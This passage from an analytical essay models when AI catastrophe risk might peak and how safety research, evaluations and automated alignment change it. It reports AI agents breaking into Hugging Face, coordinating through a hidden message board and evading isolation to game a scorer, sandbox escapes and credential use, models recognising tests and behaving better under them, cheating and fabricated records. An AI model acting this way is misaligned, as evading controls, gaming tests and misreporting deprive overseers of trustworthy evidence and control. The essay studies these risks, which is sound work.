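Gan's numbers describe a scenario, and he writes that they "are not estimates". He took the 18 months and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He added his own assumptions that state risk and step risk each make up half of the danger and that the danger rises steeply towards the end of takeoff.

The value of 0.086 for safety research also comes from a judgement. The AI Futures Project supposed that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated this policy as a twelve-month pause at the start of takeoff and solved for the research productivity that would produce the 40 percent. Twelve months at 0.086 reduce the danger ahead from 1.386 to 0.493, and the pause itself adds 0.018, for a total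 of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability. Because 0.086 was chosen to produce that figure, the model's agreement with it is not evidence that 0.086 is right.

Some conclusions depend less on these inputs than others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan also considers a full-speed probability of 25 percent. This lowers the danger ahead and the monthly state risk by the same proportion, so a month's delay helps less, but delay still becomes harmful at the same point.

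The split between state and step risk matters somewhat more. If all the danger were state risk and research were equally productive, delay would become harmful about a month earlier, near month 14.8. If it were all step risk, delay would never be harmful in this model, because pausing would add no risk.

At the very start of takeoff, delay helps under a wide range of assumptions about research. With the danger ahead held at 75 percent, safety research would have to be about fifty times less productive than Gan assumes before the first month of waiting did more harm than good. The margin is this large only because the earliest models in the scenario have a state risk of about 0.2 percent a month. If that risk were 5 percent a month and the danger ahead were unchanged, waiting would do more harm than good once research was about two and a half times less productive than Gan assumes.

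The papers by Gan and by Trammell and Aschenbrenner are working papers, and none tests its central assumptions against data on AI. The form of the equation is easier to defend than the numbers in it. Delay would make AI safer only if people learn enough during the delay to outweigh the risk from existing systems, or if hurried advances are more dangerous than slow ones.

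## When would the risk peak, and would it fall afterwards?

Nobody has measured how dangerous today's systems are or how much danger lies ahead, so nobody knows how far away the peak is. The available signs are the incidents developers disclose and the ratings they give their own models, and both became more worrying during 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It ran many copies as agents, systems that work through a task on their own, with weaker safeguards than in its products. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents were meant to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions by turning an internal server into a message board and finding a way onto the internet. They also broke into part of OpenAI's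 own research network.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' behaviour during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which assesses risks from AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI adds that the scorer didn't make the check the agents were worried about, so attacking another company did not improve their scores.

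For the timing of the peak, the most worrying fact is how long people took to understand what the agents were doing. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training. A team at OpenAI noticed activity on the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about the board. Their repairs wiped it by accident, and the agents soon built another. OpenAI uncovered the activity only after an alert on 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first note. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

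OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some training runs afterwards. The outside investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but its agreed scope did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the company's planned fixes will be enough.

### What developers' ratings show

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its own models gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the real internet.

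After disclosing the first of these cases, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the new rating reflected its "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures, so the models may have been just as dangerous in February.

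The rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 was still "low" in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Amodei called Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model a precaution that no incident had prompted, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), so the decision doesn't show greater danger either.

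OpenAI rates capability instead. In September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities.

Outsiders can check these ratings only as far as developers let them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked only for small changes, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and agreed that the catastrophic risk from models in use in mid-July was low.

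### Why none of this gives a hazard rate

A hazard rate needs both a probability and a unit of time, and "low" doesn't specify either. The risk over a year would be about 1 percent if "low" meant 0.1 percent a month, but about 11 percent if it meant 1 percent a month.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its rating on a chain of verbal claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it has. Suppose a model with undetected misalignment of this kind would always attempt something catastrophic. One reader might take the two phrases to mean 1 percent and 75 percent, which gives a risk of 0.25 percent. Another might take them to mean 5 percent and 55 percent, which gives 2.25 percent, nine times as much. Neither reader would know what period the risk covers.

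OpenAI's Critical rating describes what a model could do. How often the model would do it without instructions depends on its tendencies and the safeguards around it. A very capable model under tight control could pose less risk than a weaker one with free access to the internet.

Incident counts have a different problem, which is that they depend on how hard people look. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins, but it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about the past, but the count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports further cases that Anthropic considered much less severe, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a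 real website.

Results from tests of misbehaviour are also hard to interpret. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep them isolated, and gave them tasks that they could mostly solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. If the hazard rate followed these figures, the peak would already have passed. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The improvement may be real, or it may partly reflect the newer model being better at recognising tests.

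The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. At a constant hazard rate of 5 percent a month, the chance of avoiding one for the four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have been about 9 percent. At 1 percent a month it would have been 62 percent, and at 0.1 percent a month 95 percent. The absence of a catastrophe therefore makes the 5 percent rate unlikely, but it hardly helps to distinguish between the other two. Most of the evidence also comes from systems weaker than today's.

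### Why the peak may come late

Many people who think risk will peak sharply expect the peak near the end of a period in which AI does most AI research. During that period, AI capabilities would improve faster and faster, but people's understanding of how to control AI might not.

The takeoff scenario has this shape, but Gan assumes, without deriving it from evidence, that three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Part of this concentration follows from another assumption, that research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start, which puts half of the capability gain in the last three months. If every unit of capability were equally dangerous, those months would contain half of the danger and would be, on average, five times as dangerous as earlier months. For them to contain three quarters of the danger, the last unit of capability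 has to be nine times as dangerous as the first, even after all the safety research along the way. The last three months are then, on average, fifteen times as dangerous as earlier months.

Safety knowledge grows at a steady pace in this scenario. The first 15 months of research lower the hazard at any given level of capability by about 72 percent. The last three months lower it by only another 23 percent, while capability rises from halfway up the scale to the top. If AI sped up safety research as much as it speeds up capability research, the peak would be lower.

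The delay in understanding the Hugging Face incident shows why steady learning might be too slow. By Gan's equations, capability would rise by about 3 percent of the scale in the first ten weeks of takeoff and by about 44 percent in the last ten. If people took ten weeks to recognise a problem near the end, the model they were investigating would be badly out of date by the time they understood it.

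People may also lose the tools they need to keep up. They increasingly need AI to supervise AI, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has built a model of AI systems that help to build their successors. In this model, the assistants help people to supervise the next generation as long as people catch and fix uncooperative behaviour. If people fall behind, they can no longer rely on the assistants, and they fall further behind.

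### Has the speed-up begun?

Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with the pace before AI contributed, as the point where AI-driven research could become dangerous. SiliconANGLE reported that in August 2026 Anthropic judged it had not reached this point, but was less confident than before. In September, Anthropic repeated in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that there was no sustained doubling due to AI. METR, however, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

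METR has since estimated that AI speeds up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The estimate is for an internal model newer than the one Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic couldn't confidently claim to be below its threshold.

EleutherAI has modelled what might happen next. Its model measures AI's contribution to building AI as a multiple of the human contribution. When the two are equal, AI doubles the pace, so a speed-up of 1.9 times corresponds to a multiple of about 0.9. Among the runs where people fail to keep control, the median run reaches 20 percent uncooperative AI labour at a multiple of about 10. EleutherAI estimates that this would happen about 1.4 years after the doubling if growth continues exponentially. In the fastest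 failures, it takes about five months.

This would place a possible loss of control within a couple of years, but the calculation is fragile. METR's estimate covers one company, while the model covers AI development in general. EleutherAI also presents the model as a proof of concept, too uncertain to treat any single path as likely. Still, the calculation shows how soon a serious problem could follow a measurable speed-up.

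### A low, wide curve

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI will change the world slowly, over decades. Even when researchers invent new methods quickly, companies have to turn them into products, and organisations have to change how they work before they can use them. In the process, people find out what goes wrong while the stakes are still limited. On this view, risk would have no dramatic peak, and institutions would have time to respond.

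A low annual risk can add up to a high total risk if it lasts long enough. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which covers all technologies, the risk of catastrophe starts at only about 0.1 percent a year, but the chance that one eventually happens is about 35 percent. If AI risk follows this pattern, ending it sooner matters more than reducing it in the worst months, because no months are much riskier than the others.

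Slow adoption also protects people only from dangers that come with use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had never released. A company could develop a dangerous system at full speed while its customers were still learning to use the previous one.

However, faster research inside companies doesn't guarantee an explosive rise in capability. Researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, or each further improvement may be harder to find. Gan assumes diminishing returns of this kind, so that quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles its pace. His scenario still ends in a sprint because he also assumes that better models make research much more productive. The 2026 evidence supports the fast view in that AI is already speeding up AI research considerably, but it doesn't yet show that progress will keep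 accelerating, which a late, sharp peak requires.

### The time of perils

Both views usually assume that the danger eventually passes. For existential risks in general, this is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace to Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Toby Ord. It holds that humanity is going through a one-time dangerous period, after which civilisation will either be secure or have perished. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think there are good reasons to believe this, but say people have defended it "surprisingly little, for its importance".

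Thorstad argues that the future will be vast only if existential risk becomes very low and stays very low for a very long time. This is an objection to the common view that reducing risk today is enormously valuable because it protects a vast future. Someone who believes that risk is high now needs a separate argument for expecting it to fall that far and stay there.

Suppose that the risk of existential catastrophe is r this century and q in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/q centuries, counting this one. Removing all the risk from this century therefore gains

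$$\frac{r}{q}$$

centuries on average. If the risk this century is 20 percent, the gain depends on the later risk as follows:

| Risk in each later century | Average gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 century |
| 5% | 4 centuries |
| 1% | 20 centuries |
| 0.01% | 2,000 centuries |

If the risk stays the same forever, removing it for a century gains just one century, whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. A higher risk makes it more likely that the intervention prevents a catastrophe, but it also shortens the future that the intervention saves.

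The gain reaches thousands of centuries only if the later risk falls to about 0.01 percent a century. This is roughly the upper bound on natural existential risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, so the risk from all human technology would have to fall below the risk from asteroids and volcanoes. Solving AI safety alone would not achieve this. If pandemics and war still carried a risk of 1 percent a century, the gain would be 20 centuries instead of 2,000.

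Much of the case for AI safety holds despite the objection. A catastrophe in 2030 would be terrible for the people alive then, and someone who cares mainly about them doesn't need a theory about the next million years to want to prevent it. The objection also doesn't show that risk will stay high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it would fall because richer societies will buy more safety, though competition between countries and companies could undermine this.

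Whether the risk would fall after its peak affects which interventions look best. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more full centuries on average. Removing the risk from this century alone raises that to five, but halving it in every century raises it to nine. If nothing else will end the danger, a modest but lasting reduction can be worth more than eliminating the risk temporarily.

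### How the danger could end

Having advanced AI help to align its successors, as Gan supposes, will end the danger only if the process becomes more reliable with each generation. Suppose developers produce two generations a year and each has a 1 percent chance of going irreversibly wrong. After fifty years, the probability of at least one such failure is 63 percent. If the risk instead halves with each generation, the total stays below 2 percent however long the process continues.

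Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, sufficiently careful development sharply reduces the rate at which developers accidentally produce misaligned systems. EleutherAI keeps this rate constant in its own model, and suspects that it changes too much in the scenario and too little in the model. EleutherAI also found that, in its model, people hand over control through a long process that they have to keep managing, rather than at a single moment. The exit from the period of elevated risk would also have to work for every developer capable of building such systems, because one company's trustworthy AI doesn't make a rival's AI trustworthy.

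The risk could also fall if defences improve faster than attacks, so that dangerous systems still exist but can no longer do catastrophic harm. The evidence so far is mixed. Mozilla worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round left fewer and subtler flaws. Yet Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as Mythos 5.1 had, in code that people had been hardening all year. To end the risky period, defences would have to hold against each new generation of models and cover routes other than software, such as engineered diseases.

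Governments could also end the danger by agreeing never to build certain systems and enforcing the agreement. It would have to cover every country with enough computing power to build these systems, and last for as long as anyone could build them. If the agreement had a 2 percent chance of breaking down each year, it would have an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 36 percent chance of lasting fifty. It is therefore more promising as a way to keep the hazard rate down until another way to end the danger is ready than as a permanent solution.

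### Several peaks or a plateau

The risk might also fall and then rise again. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones that anyone can run, to soon match the abilities of the models that attacked Hugging Face. The first peak might come when one well-guarded company builds such a system, and the next when thousands of people have a copy. A new kind of capability could also raise the risk again, even if people had learned to handle the old ones.

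The end of a pause could have the same effect. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing while a developer holds capability constant. By his equations, a takeoff that would normally last 18 months would last about six and a half months if it began after a two-year pause, because the developer would have many more chips. Two years of safety research might still make the new peak lower than the one avoided, but the developer would have much less time to react to surprises.

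If there are several peaks, the hazard rate can fall for years while the risky period continues. A government that dismantled its monitoring after the first decline would be unprepared for the next rise.

In EleutherAI's central case, the risk does not fall. The uncooperative share of AI labour settles at about 25 percent, well above the 10 percent that EleutherAI, somewhat arbitrarily, treats as high risk. In a simplified version, 2 percent of cooperative labour turns uncooperative by accident in each generation, and monitoring corrects 6 percent of uncooperative labour. The uncooperative share levels off when these two flows balance, at 2/(2 + 6), or 25 percent.

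Halving the accidental rate would lower the share to 14 percent in this simplified version and to just below 10 percent in EleutherAI's full model. The effect is probably larger in the full model because uncooperative systems also weaken supervision there, so having fewer of them makes correction work better. Making detection and repair three to six times as effective would also be enough. EleutherAI concludes that developers invest far too little in safety.

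The hazard rate could keep rising even if the share of uncooperative labour levels off. If that share stays at 25 percent while the total amount of AI labour grows tenfold, the amount of uncooperative work also grows tenfold. The model treats all misbehaviour as reproducing itself in later systems, which EleutherAI acknowledges is not true today. If only a fraction of it ever does, the uncooperative share stays small.

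### Losing control without a catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a danger that has no peak because there is no single disaster. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over more of these roles, organisations that put people first may lose out to those that don't. People would gradually lose influence until they could no longer regain it.

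A hazard curve is poorly suited to a gradual loss of human control, because it shows the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month, and a gradual loss may not happen in any one month. Suppose that people make most important decisions in 2030, half of them in 2040 and hardly any in 2060. Their loss of control may be as permanent as one caused by a violent takeover, even though each month looked much like the one before.

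People with trustworthy AI advisers might see this coming and stop it, but seeing the problem wouldn't remove the incentives behind it. A company that kept human managers to preserve human influence could lose business to one that replaced them, even if the owners of both would prefer that neither company replace its managers.

As EleutherAI notes, Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent people from gradually losing control. Alignment could speed up this loss, since people will hand over more decisions to systems they have good reason to trust. Alignment progress that lowers the hazard rate could therefore also make gradual loss of control easier.

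## How does safety knowledge change the height and the length?

Safety knowledge can lower peak risk, make risk fall sooner, or both, depending on the kind of knowledge. Garfinkel counted three things as safety knowledge: evaluations that reliably show whether a system has dangerous capabilities or tends to use them, a general understanding of how serious the risk is, and reliably safe methods of building and deploying AI. Evaluations mainly lower the peak, because people can use them to decide which systems to repair or hold back. Reliably safe methods can end the risky period. A general understanding of the risk can do some of both, by making people more willing to act on evaluations and pay for safe methods.

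### Evaluations

An evaluation lowers the hazard rate only if it catches a dangerous model, somebody acts on the result, and the action works. Suppose evaluations catch 80 percent of the danger, developers act on half of the warnings, and their response removes 90 percent of the danger they act on. The hazard rate then falls by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36 percent. Perfect evaluations would increase the reduction to only 45 percent, while acting on every warning would increase it to 72 percent. Developers do miss warnings, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

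Evaluations can also make risk fall sooner, though less directly. Researchers looking for a safe training method need a way to tell whether a candidate works, and a good test lets them discard the failures quickly.

A bad test can raise the risk if the developer relaxes its safeguards because a model passed. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones with no false alarms. A model that passes has about a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that half of the models the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well during it. The chance rises to 13 percent, but a developer who doesn't know this will still treat the model as a 5 percent risk.

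### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". OpenAI reported in December 2026 that this ability grows with each generation of models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A new model may detect a test that its predecessor did not, so developers have to keep rebuilding their tests just to know as much as they did before. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

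An informal experiment suggests that this awareness can change behaviour a great deal. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, and the model took it 34 percent of the time. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate dropped to 7 percent. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison covers one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

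Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In a study described by Infobae, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, possibly because they misjudged what the test was for. Models succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but if the result holds, knowing that a model recognised a test doesn't show whether its score is too high or too low.

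Evidence from robotics is similarly unclear. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. The model appears to have behaved more safely because it suspected a test, but a test may also be easier to recognise when the danger is obvious, and obvious danger is easier to avoid. In at least one case, the model suspected a simulation, considered refusing a hazardous instruction, and carried it out anyway.

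Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) checked whether a simple detector built from the internal activity of six openly available models could tell test questions from real conversations. Given a random pair with one of each, the detector ranked them correctly more than 70 percent of the time at the best point in each model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet another AI system found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to test questions, and the detector's readings hardly predicted which responses would contain one. Test questions also differ from ordinary conversation in style, which may explain part of the signal. Even so, a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

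Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked that it was being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. The decision was probably right, but it left the developer with one fewer safeguard.

Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic and to rely on them less. Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and uses other arguments for safety alongside its test results, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI auditors that search for misbehaviour. Infobae reports that these auditors caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Such searches can reveal a problem, but RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила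 слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that they don't measure how often it occurs in real use.

Auditors can also re-examine old models with better tools. EleutherAI predicted that newer audits would find more misbehaviour in the same model, and it found support for this in Anthropic's published reports. If a first audit finds 60 problems and a later one finds 100 in the same model, the first caught at most 60 percent of the total. EleutherAI therefore recommends that developers preserve old models and audits so that people can measure how much earlier checks missed. These measurements arrive late, but they would let people estimate what today's tests miss instead of guessing.

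### A general understanding of the risk

People who take the danger seriously act on more warnings. In the example of the 80 percent test, if developers acted on nine tenths of the warnings instead of half, the hazard rate would fall by 65 percent instead of 36 with the same test. Garfinkel also hoped people would recognise that certain ways of developing AI tend to produce unsafe systems, which might lead to voluntary moratoriums. A moratorium on one dangerous technique lowers the peak for as long as people observe it.

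Understanding can also make risk fall sooner if it moves money and researchers into safety work before the need is obvious. But people often learn only from incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. A society that believes in each danger only after seeing it will start the relevant research late, and its understanding may fade after a few years without incidents.

### Reliably safe methods

A reliably safe method that arrives during the risky period shortens it, and also lowers the peak if it arrives early enough. In the worked example, the hazard rate climbs to 2 percent a month at month 30 and returns to zero at month 60, for a 45 percent probability of catastrophe. Suppose a method removes the danger completely once every developer uses it. If they adopt it at month 40, the hazard rate has already peaked at 2 percent, but the probability of catastrophe falls to 37 percent. If they adopt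 it at month 20, the hazard rate never goes above 1.3 percent a month and the probability is 12 percent.

A safety method starts to reduce risk when it is adopted, not when it is discovered. If researchers find a method at month 20 but nobody can show that it is reliable until month 40, it lowers the probability only to 37 percent. The difficulty of testing can therefore prolong the risky period even after the technical problem is solved.

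### Whether knowledge carries over

Safety knowledge has an advantage over most other protections because researchers need to discover a training method only once, and others can then easily copy it. Monitoring has to be repeated for each new system, and inspectors have to keep inspecting. Safety knowledge therefore appears in Gan's hazard equation as a stock that protects every later model.

The advantage depends on the knowledge still being true of the next kind of system. Suppose that each generation of models would be half as dangerous again as the one before if nobody knew anything about safety, and that each generation's research is enough to halve the hazard rate. The monthly hazard rate would develop as follows:

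| Generation | No safety knowledge | All knowledge carries over | 90 percent carries over | Half carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 0.75% | 0.80% | 1.06% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 0.56% | 0.69% | 1.34% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 1.84% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 0.32% | 0.59% | 2.64% |

If all the knowledge carries over, the hazard rate falls by a quarter with each generation. If half of it is lost each time, the rate rises, even though researchers work just as hard and succeed just as often. Each generation's research adds one new halving of the hazard rate, but only half of the previous total carries over. The total is 1.5 halvings in the second generation and 1.75 in the third, and it never reaches two, so the research can never make models more than four times safer than they would be without it.

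With a loss of 10 percent per generation, the hazard rate in this example stops falling at the sixth generation and then begins to rise, although the loss looks harmless in the table. To prevent that, the danger would have to stop growing, or research would have to become more productive.

Gan tests a much milder loss, in which half of any knowledge fades over the whole takeoff period. If a developer pauses capability research for the first twelve months and moves the freed computing power to safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 15 percent if no knowledge fades, and to 31 percent if it does. The pause is still very valuable, but the fading removes about a quarter of its benefit.

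Safety knowledge seems to carry over in practice, at least in part. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI systems that write software, compared successive models on the same tasks. Out of 719 cases, there were 227 in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed and Opus 4.8 did not, and only seven in which the reverse happened. Alibaba's Qwen models improved by a similar amount. Progress was smaller in the cases where both generations failed at least once. In those cases, the failure rate fell from 93.6 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 89.0 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison can't separate better safety training from other changes, but it is hard to reconcile with losing half the protection at every step. Newer models are not always safer, however. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that the third generation of Google's Gemma models resisted attacks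 less well than the second, but the fourth did better than both.

These systems are all fairly similar. A larger change, such as models that no longer reason in readable text, could make a whole body of monitoring work useless at once.

Safety knowledge can also fall behind while remaining valid. In EleutherAI's model, developers build up ways to detect and fix known misbehaviour, while the growth of AI creates new ways for misbehaviour to escape notice. Suppose that both start at 50 units, so that developers cover half of the problem. If developers add 25 units of coverage while the spread of AI adds 50 units of new problems, their knowledge grows by half, but they cover only 75 of 175 units, or 43 percent, so a larger share of the misbehaviour goes unfixed.

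### How productive is safety research?

No one has directly measured how much safety research lowers the hazard rate. The closest evidence comes from experiments on particular kinds of misbehaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds, including deceiving users, agreeing with their mistaken beliefs, and inventing facts.

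For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate evaluator then scored the method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed. Scores were averaged across several benchmarks so that a method that failed to improve on any one of them scored zero overall. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

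The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is some evidence that this kind of knowledge carries over, at least between models of the same general type.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could test theirs and adjust. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead is luck. Researchers at the leading companies might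 have done better than the volunteers, given more time and resources.

The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a researcher earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than a researcher earned in an eight-hour day, although this excludes the cost of the chips for training. In another 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea and did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

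Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version it produced scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. If weaker models can align stronger ones in this way, each generation could help make the next one safe. But the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

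None of these scores translates into a hazard rate. If the ten failures account for a fifth of the danger and a new method eliminates half of them, the hazard rate would fall by 10 percent, slightly more than a month of research achieves in Gan's scenario. If they account for only a hundredth, it would fall by half a percent. The experiment shows that research on measurable failures can be fast and cheap, but it doesn't show how much of the danger is measurable.

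### Should AI do the safety research?

Many researchers hope that AI will do most of the safety work by the time the danger peaks. There would then be far more capable AI labour than there is now, and it could study the very systems people are worried about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical plan, similar to proposals by Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike. Developers build agents that can carry out experiments, and confirm that these agents are not secretly pursuing their own goals. The agents then help to show that the next generation is safe, that generation helps with the one after it, and people gradually hand over more of the research.

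The same AI labour may speed up capability research more than safety research. Suppose capability progress raises the hazard rate by 5 percent a month and safety research lowers it by 8 percent, so that it falls by about 3 percent a month. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, the hazard rate falls by about 12 percent a month. If it makes capability research four times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, the two effects are roughly 20 and 16 percent, and the hazard rate rises by about 4 percent a month even though safety research has doubled in speed.

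A good reason to expect such a gap is that capability researchers can measure how well a model performs and adjust it, while safety researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect signs. Chen and colleagues add that their agents could try many ideas because each experiment took half an hour, whereas some serious failures may show up only when a model works for days. An agent could run 144 half-hour experiments in the time it takes to run one three-day experiment. Developers could make up for slower experiments if they chose to give safety research a larger share of their AI labour and computing power.

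The other worry is that people won't be able to tell good AI safety research from bad. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this could lead to catastrophe even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Much safety research involves judgements that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to get wrong, such as what a test on a weak model implies about a strong one. Agents trained to win human approval will make fewer of the mistakes people notice, so the remaining mistakes will be the ones people miss.

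Combining the evidence is just as difficult, because errors may not be independent. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. All three would miss it only 0.8 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but could miss it 20 percent of the time if they shared a flaw, for example if the model recognised all three as tests. Copies of one agent have the same training and are likely to share blind spots, so a hundred of their studies may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

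Other sciences have recovered from worse errors than these because later experiments exposed the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues reply that in AI safety research, the first clear sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, but current models show some of the behaviour that worries them. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible programming tasks. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the monitor flagged only 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. This result is more reassuring, though Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

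Human safety research also contains undetected errors, and refusing AI help would leave many dangers unstudied. So the case against relying on AI is strongest for work that nobody can check. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks partly for this reason. On such problems, AI labour could quickly remove many known dangers and so lower the peak. Ending the risky period is harder because it requires good evidence that a new kind of system has no serious undiscovered failures. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for that work, neither of which is ready: train them on easier problems and hope the skill carries over, or break hard judgements into parts that people can check.

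## How do defences change the height and the length?

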